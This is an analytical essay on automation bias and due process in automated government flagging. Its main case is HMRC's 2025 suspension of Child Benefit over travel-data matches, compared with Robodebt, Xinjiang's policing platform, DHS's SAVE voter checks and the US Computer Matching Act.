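# Automation bias and due process when automated flags trigger immediate state action

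## What lies between a computer flag and an act of the state

Many public bodies now search their records by computer for people who may have broken a rule or lost an entitlement. These searches produce flags, which mark a person or a record as suspect, ineligible or in need of attention. Often a flag leads only to a further check, but sometimes it leads immediately to an adverse action, in which the state takes away or withholds something from a person, such as money, immigration status, entry at a border or liberty. For American benefit programmes, the U.S. Code lists the usual forms of adverse action as the suspension, termination, reduction or final denial of a payment.

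Due process and automation bias both bear on what happens between a computer flag and the state's action. Due process, studied by lawyers, is the set of procedures the state owes a person before or after an adverse action. Automation bias, studied by psychologists, is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to rely on the absence of one, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, trace research on the bias to aircraft cockpits and caution that officials who work with computers do not always show it.

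HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the United Kingdom to receive it. By October 2025 HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. It later found 38% of them ineligible and cleared 59%, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The remaining cases were still open in April 2026.

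### One parent, five steps

Nora Byrne is an invented claimant, but her case follows the procedure HMRC used in 2025. She lives in Belfast with two children and works for a local employer. One summer the three of them fly from Belfast to Spain for a week. They fly back to Dublin because the tickets are cheaper, then drive home across the land border. Her case then passes through five steps: data, flag, review, action and challenge.

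The data come from airlines, which must send passengers' details to the Home Office, the British interior ministry, before travel. They include people who booked but then stayed at home. In 2025 the programme used only flight data, so it had no record of returns by ferry, by the Channel Tunnel or by road from Ireland. Nora's file therefore contains one departure and no return. Every entry is correct, but somebody could wrongly infer from the file that she never came back.

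The flag comes from matching two sets of records. HMRC sends the Home Office a list of claimants, and the Home Office compares it with the travel records and sends back those who appear to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The Home Office had told HMRC that a match could not establish where a person lived and was only a starting point for enquiries. The matching also went further back than anyone had planned, covering five years of travel instead of the 12 months in an earlier pilot. HMRC noticed this only after the matching had begun, and some of the claims it questioned were for children born after the supposed absence.

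At the third step, an official opens Nora's case. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs of continuing work in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC wrote to anyone. This kind of check, called independent verification, tests a flag against evidence other than the data that produced it, before the agency acts. It would have cleared Nora, because her payslips showed that she was still working in the UK. But for the 2025 rollout HMRC had only temporary staff available, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

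HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making and that staff suspended the payments by hand. It is doubtful that this was meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. By HMRC's own account, these staff lacked the experience for the check most likely to clear someone like Nora. They could screen out crown servants abroad, dead claimants and people already under enquiry, but otherwise they had little information beyond the flag. With so little information, they may also have been influenced by prejudice. Selective adherence is the habit of following automated advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype or an existing belief. An official who already suspects that families with foreign surnames leave and go on claiming may check their flags less carefully.

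HMRC then acts by stopping the payment as soon as it opens the enquiry, and Nora loses £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates. A trigger is the rule or habit by which a flag leads to an action without further deliberation. It can be part of the software or an office instruction. HMRC had reasons for its trigger. Claimants need not reconfirm their entitlement until a child turns 16, so a wrong payment can continue for years, and HMRC had found the claimant ineligible in 61% of the enquiries it opened in the pilot. It expected the eligible minority to face a small administrative burden, and thought this better than asking every family to reconfirm its claim periodically.

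Because Spain belongs to the European Economic Area, Nora receives a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and has a month to supply return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the school and a summary from her doctor. This is the challenge, the last of the five steps. If HMRC accepts her evidence, it restores the payments. If it refuses, she can ask for an internal reconsideration and then appeal. If she does not answer, HMRC ends her entitlement. She never gets a prior hearing, meaning a chance to answer, in writing or in person, before the adverse action takes effect. HMRC reversed the order in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before it suspends anything, and staff check payroll records first.

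It is hard to say at which of the five steps the state decided Nora's case. The answer matters legally because European law includes a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. Binns and Veale write in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that real decisions often run through several stages, some manual and some automated, which can affect people in different ways. A rule about "the decision" has to apply to one of those stages.

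### Where flags come from

Nora's flag came from a match. Matches go wrong when one of the files has gaps, as hers did, or when the computer joins the records of two different people. Legal scholar Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes an American system for tracing parents who owe child support. The system wrongly identified a man as owing $206,000, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to persuade the district attorney's office of the error.

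A flag can also come from a fixed rule that a programmer has written into the software, such as one that refuses any applicant whose income exceeds a set figure. Such a rule can be wrong even when the data are correct. Citron reports that programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. One of them refused Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in no federal or state law.

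A statistical scoring system instead uses past cases to estimate how likely it is that a person with given characteristics has, say, made a false claim, and it flags those who score high. The Dutch tax authorities used such a system, with nationality among its criteria, to select benefit applicants for closer scrutiny. A score is harder to contest than a match. Nora can answer a match with a boarding pass because the match implies a specific fact about her, that she left and stayed away. A score implies only that she resembles people who turned out to be ineligible, which may well be true even if she is eligible.

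The fourth source is a watchlist of names that officials have already judged suspect. The system flags anyone who appears to be on it. A flag can be wrong because officials listed someone without good grounds or because the computer mistook a traveller for someone else. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) gives the example of the American No-Fly List, where crude software could not tell similar names apart and flagged military veterans, government officials and toddlers. The government would not tell people whether they were on the list.

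Very little of this requires machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from large amounts of data. Neither comparing two lists nor applying Colorado's rules required it. The harm depends far more on what an agency does with a flag than on how sophisticated the software is. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) take a compatible view in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, although they have the opposite worry, that lawmakers will burden useful tools with too much procedure. They place the uses of AI in benefit offices on a scale, from software that turns scanned forms into text to software that decides claims alone, and argue that safeguards should increase with a tool's influence on the outcome. Flagging claims as fraudulent without further investigation falls near the dangerous end of their scale. They also give a reason not to idealise the officials whom computers assist or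 replace, which is that in 2022 nearly half of the denials in the main American food assistance programme rested on a wrong human decision or lacked proper notice.

### Two ways of being wrong

Nora is a false positive, someone the system flagged on a mistaken suspicion. The Belfast news site The Detail reported a real case in *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. A father from Staines-upon-Thames took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying out of and back into Heathrow. HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit.

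A false negative is the opposite error, in which the system misses a person to whom the suspicion does apply. An example would be a family that moved to France by ferry in 2025 and went on claiming. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If the Home Office reported absences of four weeks instead of 12, it would find more families who had really left, but also a great many more on long holidays. Agencies also do not respond to both errors equally. Citron remarks that if a terrorist slips through airport screening, officials may well study the algorithm and fix it, but they probably will not if the same algorithm picks out a four-year-old.

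The expected number of false positives depends in part on the base rate, the share of the checked population for whom the suspicion is true. An official deciding whether to act on a flag needs to know the system's precision, the share of flagged people who are rightly flagged. A programme that checks millions of people for something rare can have poor precision even if it is wrong about only a small share of them.

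HMRC's 38% is a rough measure of precision. HMRC eventually let claimants confirm their residence by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left the country. It also ended the entitlement of people who never replied. The published results don't list them separately, so they presumably count among the ineligible, and some may have been living in the country all along.

### What due process protects

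Due process protects Nora from losing her Child Benefit by mistake, on a whim or without having a say, though it does not guarantee that she keeps it. Its main parts are notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial decision-maker.

The parts of due process depend on one another. Notice has to tell the person what is in issue, what evidence the agency holds and how it will decide. A letter telling Nora only that she may have left the country gives her little she can check or answer. If it names the flight from Belfast and adds that HMRC has no record of a return, she will see within a minute what happened. After the decision, reasons give the same kind of information to her and to anyone who reviews it. The chance to answer lets her supply facts the agency does not have, and an impartial decision-maker is someone still open to being persuaded by them.

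The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the U.S. Constitution bar government from depriving a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property includes a benefit to which a statute entitles someone. Courts balance the interests involved to decide how much of a hearing the person gets and whether it must come before the deprivation. For computer matches in federal benefit programmes, Congress has set the order in the U.S. Code. Before an agency changes or stops a payment, it must normally verify the match independently, send the person its findings and wait until the deadline for a reply has passed. There is an exception for threats to public health or safety.

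British and Commonwealth lawyers speak of natural justice or procedural fairness. Judges developed it from two maxims, that a decision-maker must hear the other side and that nobody may be judge in their own cause. Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out a right to good administration, which includes the right to be heard before an adverse individual measure is taken, access to one's file, and reasons for decisions. The article applies to the EU's own institutions, but national authorities applying EU law owe similar duties under its general principles.

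### When the action comes first

If the state acts first, and the person reviewing the action tends to accept the computer's flag, how much protection does the right to be heard still provide?

If HMRC stops Nora's payment at once but an official with an open mind then reads her reply, she goes short for some weeks and gets her money back. An official who leans towards the flag but must hear from Nora before acting will have her payslips on the desk, and ignoring them takes some effort. Either fault alone leaves a way to correct a mistaken flag, but together they remove both corrections. The official then acts when the flag is nearly the only evidence and is easiest to defer to. By the time Nora asks for a reconsideration, the file holds a flag and an official decision that agrees with it. A tired reviewer could take these for two pieces of evidence, although the decision rests on the flag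 and adds no new evidence. If Nora is too ill or too discouraged to reply, her silence also counts against her.

The requirement that hearing officers be impartial may not protect people against automation bias. Citron explains that American courts generally disqualify an officer for a personal connection with the case, such as a financial stake. An officer who believes that computers seldom err has no such connection, and Citron concludes that the guarantee of an impartial reviewer "may be illusory".

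That conclusion assumes that hearing officers do defer to computers, which Kazim and Tomlinson would not take for granted in any particular office. The British figures are also evidence against the bleakest version of it. HMRC reversed itself in 14,156 cases, and by mid-November 2025 it had finished three quarters of the enquiries in which it found the claimant eligible. But it changed course only after a surge of phone calls, press reports and questions from members of Parliament. And 5,327 of those claimants got their money back through the payroll check, which required nothing from them and which HMRC could run in weeks once it had trained its temporary staff.

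## Systems built to act as soon as a flag appears

A system contains a trigger when nothing likely to happen between the flag and the action could prevent the action, whether or not a person takes part. HMRC's staff suspended every payment by hand, yet the flag determined the outcome in nearly every case. One sign of a trigger is that staff discard very few flags. In HMRC's 2024 pilot, early checks removed 14% of the matches from the Home Office. In the 2025 rollout, which omitted the payroll check, they removed 5%, or 2,077 of 40,537, according to the National Audit Office. Staff would also discard few flags if the flags were very accurate, so a low removal rate proves little by itself. But about six in ten of the families whose payments HMRC then stopped turned out to be eligible.

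### Four ways to build a trigger

In the most direct design, the software issues the decision itself. It finds that a record meets some condition, generates a letter and changes the payment, as when Michigan's unemployment system accused people of fraud without an official looking at the case. The adverse action happens unless somebody intervenes, and often nobody has that job. Such a system may also set a deadline after which silence counts as confirmation. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, calculated welfare debts from averaged income when people did not supply their payslips. A deadline of this kind treats people as having conceded even if they did not reply because they had moved house, were in hospital or took the letter for a fraud. HMRC had to announce that its letters were not a scam, in a statement that appears in Revenuebenefits' *hmrc child benefit checks*.

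Other agencies suspend the payment or the legal status first and investigate afterwards. An official may not see this as a decision, because the person's entitlement has yet to be settled. HMRC told the National Audit Office that the law let it act where there appeared to be a question over someone's eligibility. But a flag always raises such a question, and if that is enough to justify a suspension, the official has nothing left to consider.

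Deliberation can also be lost between agencies, when one passes on a flag and the next treats it as a decision. In 2025 American immigration officials ended the records of foreign students whose names matched police files, and some universities then treated the students as having lost their status. A check can be missed this way without anyone removing it, because each agency can assume the other has done it. Batch processing makes this mistake easier, because the receiving agency gets a file of several thousand names that looks final and doesn't include the compilers' reservations.

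In the remaining design, an alert sends an officer to the person, either at a border post or at home. The officer could investigate and leave without detaining anyone. But being sent suggests to the officer that there is something to find, and an officer who lets a suspect go may have to answer for it if the alert was right. Detaining a harmless person will usually cause the officer much less trouble, so detention becomes the default even if no rule requires it.

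Agencies combine these features freely. HMRC's rollout had a default suspension, a deadline for replies, large batches and a deleted check.

### How HMRC's pilot became a trigger

HMRC began talks with the Home Office about travel data in 2021, and the two departments chose the Digital Economy Act as the legal basis for sharing it. The Act requires a pilot, so HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and received 4,262 matches. It removed 79 on simple grounds, such as a claimant's death, and another 527 because payroll records pointed to continuing work in the UK. It suspended the other 3,656 and eventually found 2,245 of them ineligible. That is 61% of the enquiries it opened, or 54% of the matches it investigated, including the 527 it cleared using payroll records.

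The pilot already suspended payments before asking questions. HMRC had at first invited claimants to telephone interviews, but few attended and it dropped the interviews. Eligible families were protected mainly by the payroll check, which takes some judgement. For example, a company director can stay on a British payroll while living elsewhere.

HMRC dropped the check in May 2025, at a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff. The experienced tax credits staff it had planned to use were not available in time, so the work would have fallen to temporary staff. No senior official was in charge of the programme, and nobody formally assessed what the change would do. HMRC told the auditors that its staff had "felt empowered" to make these decisions at a working level.

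At the same workshop, HMRC lengthened the form from the pilot's 14 questions to 73 in the 14-page letter for people who had flown to the European Economic Area. HMRC had learned in the pilot that it needed more information about people with residence rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. But it never tested the longer form, and it sent it to everyone who had flown to one of those countries, whatever their nationality. A British family back from a week in Spain had to work through questions added for people in a different legal position.

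Nobody had decided on the five-year search, and HMRC missed it at first because the match rate looked similar to the pilot's. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* reports that parents received letters about holidays up to three years earlier and had to find proof that they had returned.

Outside oversight did not catch any of this. A government board that reviews data-sharing had examined the pilot, but its remit covered only the sharing of the data, not HMRC's later use of them. HMRC considered the payroll check an internal matter and did not tell the board about dropping it. The Detail found that HMRC's data protection assessment had called the risk of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable" and had left errors to be corrected on appeal.

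The speed of the rollout then increased the harm from mistakes. HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week until the middle of September 2025, and increased the number to 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October. Claimants had a month to reply, so HMRC was suspending thousands of new payments before it could learn much from the previous batches. HMRC says it realised around mid-October that it had to act. In the two weeks beginning 13 and 20 October it opened more than 9,800 enquiries, about two fifths of the total. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month, with almost 15,000 matches still waiting.

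When an agency works in batches, a systematic gap in its data can lead it to investigate many eligible people. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants living in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them eligible, its chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). An experienced official who had handled twenty of these cases in a row would probably have noticed the Dublin airport problem, but it is much harder to notice when the cases are scattered among 23,794 and the replies arrive weeks later.

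Confirmed ineligibility fell from 54% of investigated matches in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to let people confirm their residence by telephone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. The five-year search may also have contributed, since it made mistaken matches, such as those involving unborn children, more likely. Nobody has separated these effects. The missing payroll check can't explain the fall, because the National Audit Office calculated both percentages from all the matches HMRC investigated, including those that payroll records cleared, whether HMRC looked at the records before or after suspending payments. But because HMRC dropped the check, it stopped payments to 5,327 families whom payroll records later cleared.

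HMRC rebuilt the process in March 2026. It restored the payroll check, gave a month's notice, and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. It also excluded children born after the absence and people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and asked for two items of evidence instead of four. If a claimant does not answer the first letter, HMRC suspends the payment and allows another month before deciding on entitlement. HMRC started with 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked every case.

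By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new rules and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. That share may rise, because ineligible cases took longer to close in the first rollout. If an early payroll check had removed the 5,327 families from the first rollout, a similar share of the remaining cases, 49%, would have been ineligible. So the new process seems to find ineligible claimants at about the expected rate, while stopping far fewer payments to eligible ones.

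### Why the published counts differ

Newspapers reported in January 2026 that HMRC had wrongly stopped payments to more than 17,000 families. In June, the National Audit Office put the figure at 14,156. Time alone could not have reduced the number, because a family whose payments were stopped by mistake remains in the count.

The higher figure came from HMRC. Marks had told the Treasury Committee that payments to 17,048 claimants, 71% of the total, had resumed by the end of December, as Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported. He corrected the figure in March because HMRC had wrongly included cases it had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of his letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). HMRC's corrected number of eligible claimants for the end of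 December is 12,800.

The early press reports gave the provisional figures accurately, but those figures were also a misleading guide to how many flags would finally prove wrong. HMRC could clear a family as soon as it found a payslip or took a telephone call, but it took much longer to conclude that someone had left. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the cases that eventually ended in the claimant's favour and 10% of the others. Of all the cases closed by then, 8% were ineligible, and by the end of February the share was 41%.

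Much of that rise may consist of claimants who never answered HMRC. In January Marks described 5,600 open cases in which claimants had not responded and HMRC took them to have left the country. Over January and February the number of claimants confirmed as ineligible rose from about 1,000 to 9,600. If most of the 5,600 never replied, more than half of the confirmed cases are based on a lack of response. That is some evidence of emigration, because a family that has moved to Canada will probably not answer a letter sent to its old address in Leeds, but it is weaker evidence than the word "confirmed" suggests.

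The National Audit Office wrote in its press notice that over 8,000 eligible claimants had lost payments without warning, and Dunton (2026) repeated the figure in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*. This third figure, lower than the others, appears to include the 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through its enquiries but not the 5,327 whom it cleared through payroll records. Both groups had lost their payments, so their total, 14,156, is the better measure of wrongful suspensions. By late July 2026 Marks put the number at about 14,400, or 61% of the closed cases.

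The count of eligible people in the pilot also rose. HMRC first counted 933 among the 3,656 who received letters, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, which left nearly three quarters ineligible. The auditors later counted 1,411. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that around 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal. HMRC was still describing the pilot as nearly three quarters successful when it defended the rollout to Parliament in November 2025.

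### The platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. It combines records from checkpoints, telephones, home visits and many other sources, and sends officers to investigate the people it flags. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that the reasons for suspicion included lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity.

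According to a secret bulletin from June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang as suspicious between 19 and 25 June. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two in three of those flagged lost their liberty. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the bulletin in 2019 as part of the leaked China Cables. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents a fabrication, but specialists the journalists consulted judged them genuine.

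Officials had not necessarily cleared the remaining third. Some may have been hard to find, or under another form of control. Even so, the bulletin describes detention by local officials, not by software alone. They handled the names and sent most of those people to the camps, too quickly to allow much inquiry into each person.

HMRC's rollout had the same basic arrangement. A computer selected people by the thousand, officials received them as a list, and the institution expected one particular response to each name. HMRC's early checks let 95% of the matches through, so its officials discarded a smaller share of flags than those in the other system. That share isn't enough to judge a system by, because it shows how firmly the flag controls the action but doesn't measure the harm the action does.

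The harm was far greater in Xinjiang. HMRC repaid the money, but nobody can give detainees back a year in a camp. British claimants could telephone, appeal, talk to a journalist or write to a member of Parliament, and HMRC changed course within weeks when enough of them did. The Xinjiang authorities ran their programme in secret and punished people who complained.

The flags also differ in what would make them wrong. HMRC's flag suggests that a parent no longer lives in the UK, which is either true or false, and a payslip can help settle it. A Xinjiang flag may suggest only that someone is the kind of person the state distrusts. If officials treat unusual electricity use as suspicious in itself, a person who did use a lot of electricity has no mistake to point to. Better data would have prevented most of HMRC's false positives, but in Xinjiang it would have helped the police detain more of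 the people the government had already chosen to treat as dangerous.

### Whether the savings require suspension first

HMRC had a serious case for its programme. Fraud and error cost the welfare system almost £10 billion a year, according to the UK government's *Autumn Budget 2024* (2024), and HMRC puts the loss in Child Benefit at £270 million. Most of the Child Benefit loss comes from people not reporting changes in their lives, and a family that has moved away has little reason to report it. HMRC estimated that using the travel data to find about 75,000 ineligible claims would save £366 million over five years. It expected a return of about £14 for every pound spent on this and some smaller checks, compared with the £3 that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually ask for.

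The number of claimants is also a good reason for HMRC to match records, but it can do that and write to the people flagged without stopping their money first. HMRC cannot interview 6.9 million families, and asking all of them to reconfirm their claims would trouble many honest people to find a few who had left. HMRC told reporters for The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* that the data let it write to fewer than 2% of claimants instead.

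The financial reason for suspending payments first is that every week of delay costs money. Nora's payment for two children comes to about £195 a month, and the average family on Child Benefit has slightly fewer than two. At that rate, paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants in the first rollout for one more month would have cost HMRC about £1.8 million, or about 3% of its £60 million estimate of the rollout's savings. The same calculation for the pilot, which had a better success rate, gives about £440,000 out of £15 million, also about 3%.

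Ending a claim in October rather than September costs HMRC little because most of the savings come from discovering a claim that would otherwise have continued for much longer. HMRC's £60 million in savings works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, more than a family with two children receives in two and a half years. HMRC can also try to recover the extra month as an overpayment, though it may have trouble collecting from people who live abroad.

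The £1.8 million has to be weighed against the money that HMRC withheld from families who were entitled to it. At the same rate, a month's suspension for 14,400 families comes to £2.8 million. HMRC paid this money back, so it was not lost like an irrecoverable overpayment, but a refund in November does little to help a parent who cannot pay for the school bus in October. HMRC never measured how long families waited on average. It handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. The auditors' report does not give the cost of the staff time spent correcting the errors.

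HMRC had another reason for suspending payments. An internal report quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* said that suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". This is plausible, because people put off answering official letters and missing money gets their attention. But it only supports suspending the payments of people who have ignored a letter. The process HMRC adopted in March 2026 does this, so people who answer in time keep their payments.

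Deterrence is a fairly weak argument for acting immediately. Someone who means to go on claiming from abroad will presumably care about the chance of discovery and about having to repay years of benefit. One extra month of Child Benefit seems unlikely to change their decision. Many overpayments also go to people who forgot to report a move or did not know they had to, and they cannot be deterred by a threat they have never heard of.

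HMRC took the high proportion of ineligible claims in the pilot as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments at once. That proportion does show that the enquiries were worth opening, but when to stop payments is a separate decision, and HMRC's own forecasts suggest that the timing made little difference to total savings. In November 2025 Marks promised that claimants would in future have a month to reply before any suspension. He still expected savings of about £350 million over five years, according to the summary of his letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025).

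In September 2026 he lowered his expectations, telling the committee that the savings would fall short of £350 million. He gave no new figure and did not blame the month's notice. The auditors attribute the first year's shortfall to HMRC opening fewer enquiries and finding fewer ineligible claimants than planned. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering deliberately extending the search period, which it had previously done unintentionally. It would add safeguards against pursuing absences from before the claim began and against investigating the same person twice for the same absence.

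Acting first would be much easier to justify if delay could cause most of the loss. If an agency sends a single large refund to a bank account that a criminal gang controls, it may never recover the money, and giving a month's notice would defeat the purpose of the check. The agency could reasonably hold the payment while someone reviews the case that day. Child Benefit is paid in small, regular amounts, so an agency can usually ask first without risking a large loss.

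## How often flags are wrong and the duty to check them first

An agency that asks before acting delays its correct flags in order to protect the people behind the wrong ones. How good a bargain that is depends on precision, which follows from the base rate, b, and two other quantities. The detection rate, d, is the share of people the system flags among those to whom the suspicion applies, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share it flags by mistake among everyone else. Then:

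precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction represents the people rightly flagged, and the bottom represents everyone flagged.

Suppose an agency checks a million people, 1% of whom have broken some rule, and its system correctly classifies 98% of both the rule-breakers and the others. It flags 9,800 of the 10,000 rule-breakers and 19,800 of the 990,000 others. The agency can truthfully call the system 98% accurate, yet about two thirds of its 29,600 flags are wrong.

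If the same system checks a million people of whom 20% have broken the rule, it produces 196,000 correct flags and 16,000 mistaken ones, so precision rises from 33% to 92%. If only one person in a thousand has broken it, precision falls below 5%. Precision therefore depends on the population being checked as well as the system, and HMRC's 38% is a poor guide to how precise similar matching would be among, say, state pensioners.

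### One wrong flag in ten thousand

Very few people on American voter lists are noncitizens, so even a low error rate can make a large share of citizenship flags wrong. Since 2025, state officials have used Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to search whole voter lists for possible noncitizens. By one reported count, 60 million voter checks produced about 24,000 flags. If SAVE wrongly flagged only 0.01% of citizens, about 6,000 of those flags, or a quarter, would be wrong.

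A headline accuracy of 98% would be very little help in estimating how many of the 24,000 flags are wrong. It might mean that SAVE gives the right result for 98% of all voters, but nearly every registered voter is a citizen, so a program that never flagged anybody would score higher. It could not mean that SAVE wrongly flags 2% of citizens, because that would be about 1.2 million people.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE on 7 December 2026. SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, and 22% of those people turned out to be citizens, reports Stella (2026) in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*. Together the two percentages imply that SAVE wrongly flagged about one in 25,000 of the voters it checked, a very low error rate even though more than a fifth of its flags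 were wrong.

The think tank considers the true share of citizens "likely higher", probably in part because a citizen who never answers an official letter is not counted as a mistake. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) quotes the government's total of 28,635 flags among more than 65 million voters in 26 states. That is 0.044%, more than twice the study's rate, perhaps because the two counts cover different states or stages of review.

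Some local results are far worse. SAVE flagged 691 voters in St. Louis County, Missouri, according to Mother Jones' *The Federal Database That Could Upend the Midterm Elections* (2026). The county immediately found that 35% were naturalised citizens, and a comparison with passport data in January 2026 cut the list to 133, so at least 81% of the flags were wrong. In one Texas county more than half were wrong, according to *What Is the SAVE System?*, a guide by the voting-rights group Campaign Legal Center. Journalists and campaigners naturally pick out the worst places. But an office that waits for voters to write in will also find fewer mistakes than St. Louis County, which searched for them more actively.

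An average false-positive rate also doesn't show whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often than others. If 5 million of the 60 million voters were naturalised, and all 6,000 voters wrongly flagged were among them, the false-positive rate for naturalised voters would be 0.12%, twelve times the average.

### Why flags are wrong

Sometimes the computer matches a record to the wrong person, as in the American child-support case. Comparing more identifiers usually settles this. The computer can also fail to find someone's own record because the names differ. The Campaign Legal Center notes that state election officials warned DHS in December 2025 that SAVE might flag married women who had changed their names.

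Outdated records caused the SAVE errors that voters have described in court. Immigrants often get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and they do not have to tell the Social Security Administration (SSA) when they naturalise. Its files may keep listing them as noncitizens until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. The SSA itself had warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own programmes but that "if used later for other purposes, it may not be current". This warning appears in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. One Virginia voter tried to correct the record before the November 2025 elections and failed.

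An official can also misread a record that is correct and current. Nora Byrne's departure from Belfast was weak evidence that she had emigrated. SAVE sometimes returns a request for a full Social Security number or an immigration number, which means only that its search was inconclusive. An official who treats that request as evidence of foreign nationality makes the same kind of mistake.

Checking the facts does not help if the rule is wrong, as some of Colorado's were, so somebody also has to compare the rule with the law. A Colorado official could have confirmed a cancer patient's exact income and still have unlawfully refused her Medicaid.

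Stale records, bad proxies and wrong rules tend to affect many people at once. A faulty line of code applies to everyone who meets its condition, and the gap in the SSA's files can affect anyone who naturalised after getting a Social Security number, so a neighbourhood of new citizens may receive dozens of letters in the same week. But finding one error can clear hundreds of people, and DHS has had to correct results for five states in which SAVE had misidentified citizens. Shared errors also make small trials unreliable. A test of SAVE in a county with few naturalised citizens would probably have found almost nothing wrong.

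### Checking against a different record

Independent verification can greatly improve precision. In the invented example, the system produced 9,800 correct flags and 19,800 mistaken ones. Suppose an official checks each flag against a second source, and clears 95% of the people wrongly flagged but also 5% of those rightly flagged. That leaves 9,310 correct flags and 990 mistaken ones, which raises precision from 33% to 90%.

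The calculation assumes that the second source makes different mistakes from the first. If it is a copy, it will confirm all 19,800 mistakes, and the official will think that two databases agree. Passport data suit the citizenship check because an immigrant who naturalises may soon apply for a passport, which creates a new record of citizenship while the Social Security file stays unchanged. A passport is strong evidence that the flag is wrong, but not having one proves little, so the 133 people left on St. Louis County's list may include more citizens.

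Agencies object that verification takes staff time. The objection is weak where the suspected problem is rare and the system flags few people. If each of the government's 28,635 SAVE flags took an hour to check, the work would occupy about 16 people across 26 states for a year. The objection is stronger for an agency like HMRC, with its 40,000 matches and temporary staff.

### What the 1988 Act requires

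Congress made verification a legal duty in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which amended the Privacy Act of 1974. The U.S. Code defines a matching programme as a computerised comparison of two or more automated systems of records, or of a federal system with non-federal records. The definition covers only comparisons that concern federal employees and payroll, or that check eligibility or compliance or recover money in federal benefit programmes.

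Before sharing the records, the agencies must sign an agreement stating the purpose of the match, a specific estimate of any savings, the procedure for verifying results and any assessments of the records' accuracy. Anyone may request a copy. The agreement lasts at most 18 months and can be extended by a year if the programme does not change. HMRC's rollout would have struggled to meet that condition because it changed the pilot.

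When a match produces a flag, the agency must verify it, notify the person and wait before acting. The notice must explain how to contest the findings, and the wait is 30 days unless the programme sets its own deadline for replies. The Act expressly covers suspensions, so an agency must take these steps even before stopping a payment provisionally.

Verification means "investigation and confirmation of specific information relating to an individual". If the match concerns money, the agency must confirm the amount, when the person had it and whether the person could use it. The last check is needed because matches often rely on the name on an account, which may not show whose money it is. For example, a woman's name may be on her elderly mother's bank account so that she can pay the bills, and a computer that compares account holders with benefit claimants will count the mother's savings as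 the daughter's.

An agency's Data Integrity Board, an internal body that oversees matching, can waive verification only if the information is limited to a person's identity and the benefits another agency has paid, and the board has a high degree of confidence that it is accurate. There is also an exception for public health and safety. If waiting out the notice period might endanger the public, the exception lifts the duty to verify as well as the duty to wait. An agency facing an urgent danger could presumably still make a quick phone call, but the Act does not require one.

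The Act's larger gaps are in its definitions. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes foreign students. It generally leaves out matches an agency makes within its own records, although those records can be as stale or misleading as another agency's. It also leaves out many tax matches, counterintelligence matches and searches for evidence against a named person once an investigation has begun. The last exclusion is easier to defend, because an investigator who starts with a particular suspect already has some reason for suspicion besides the match.

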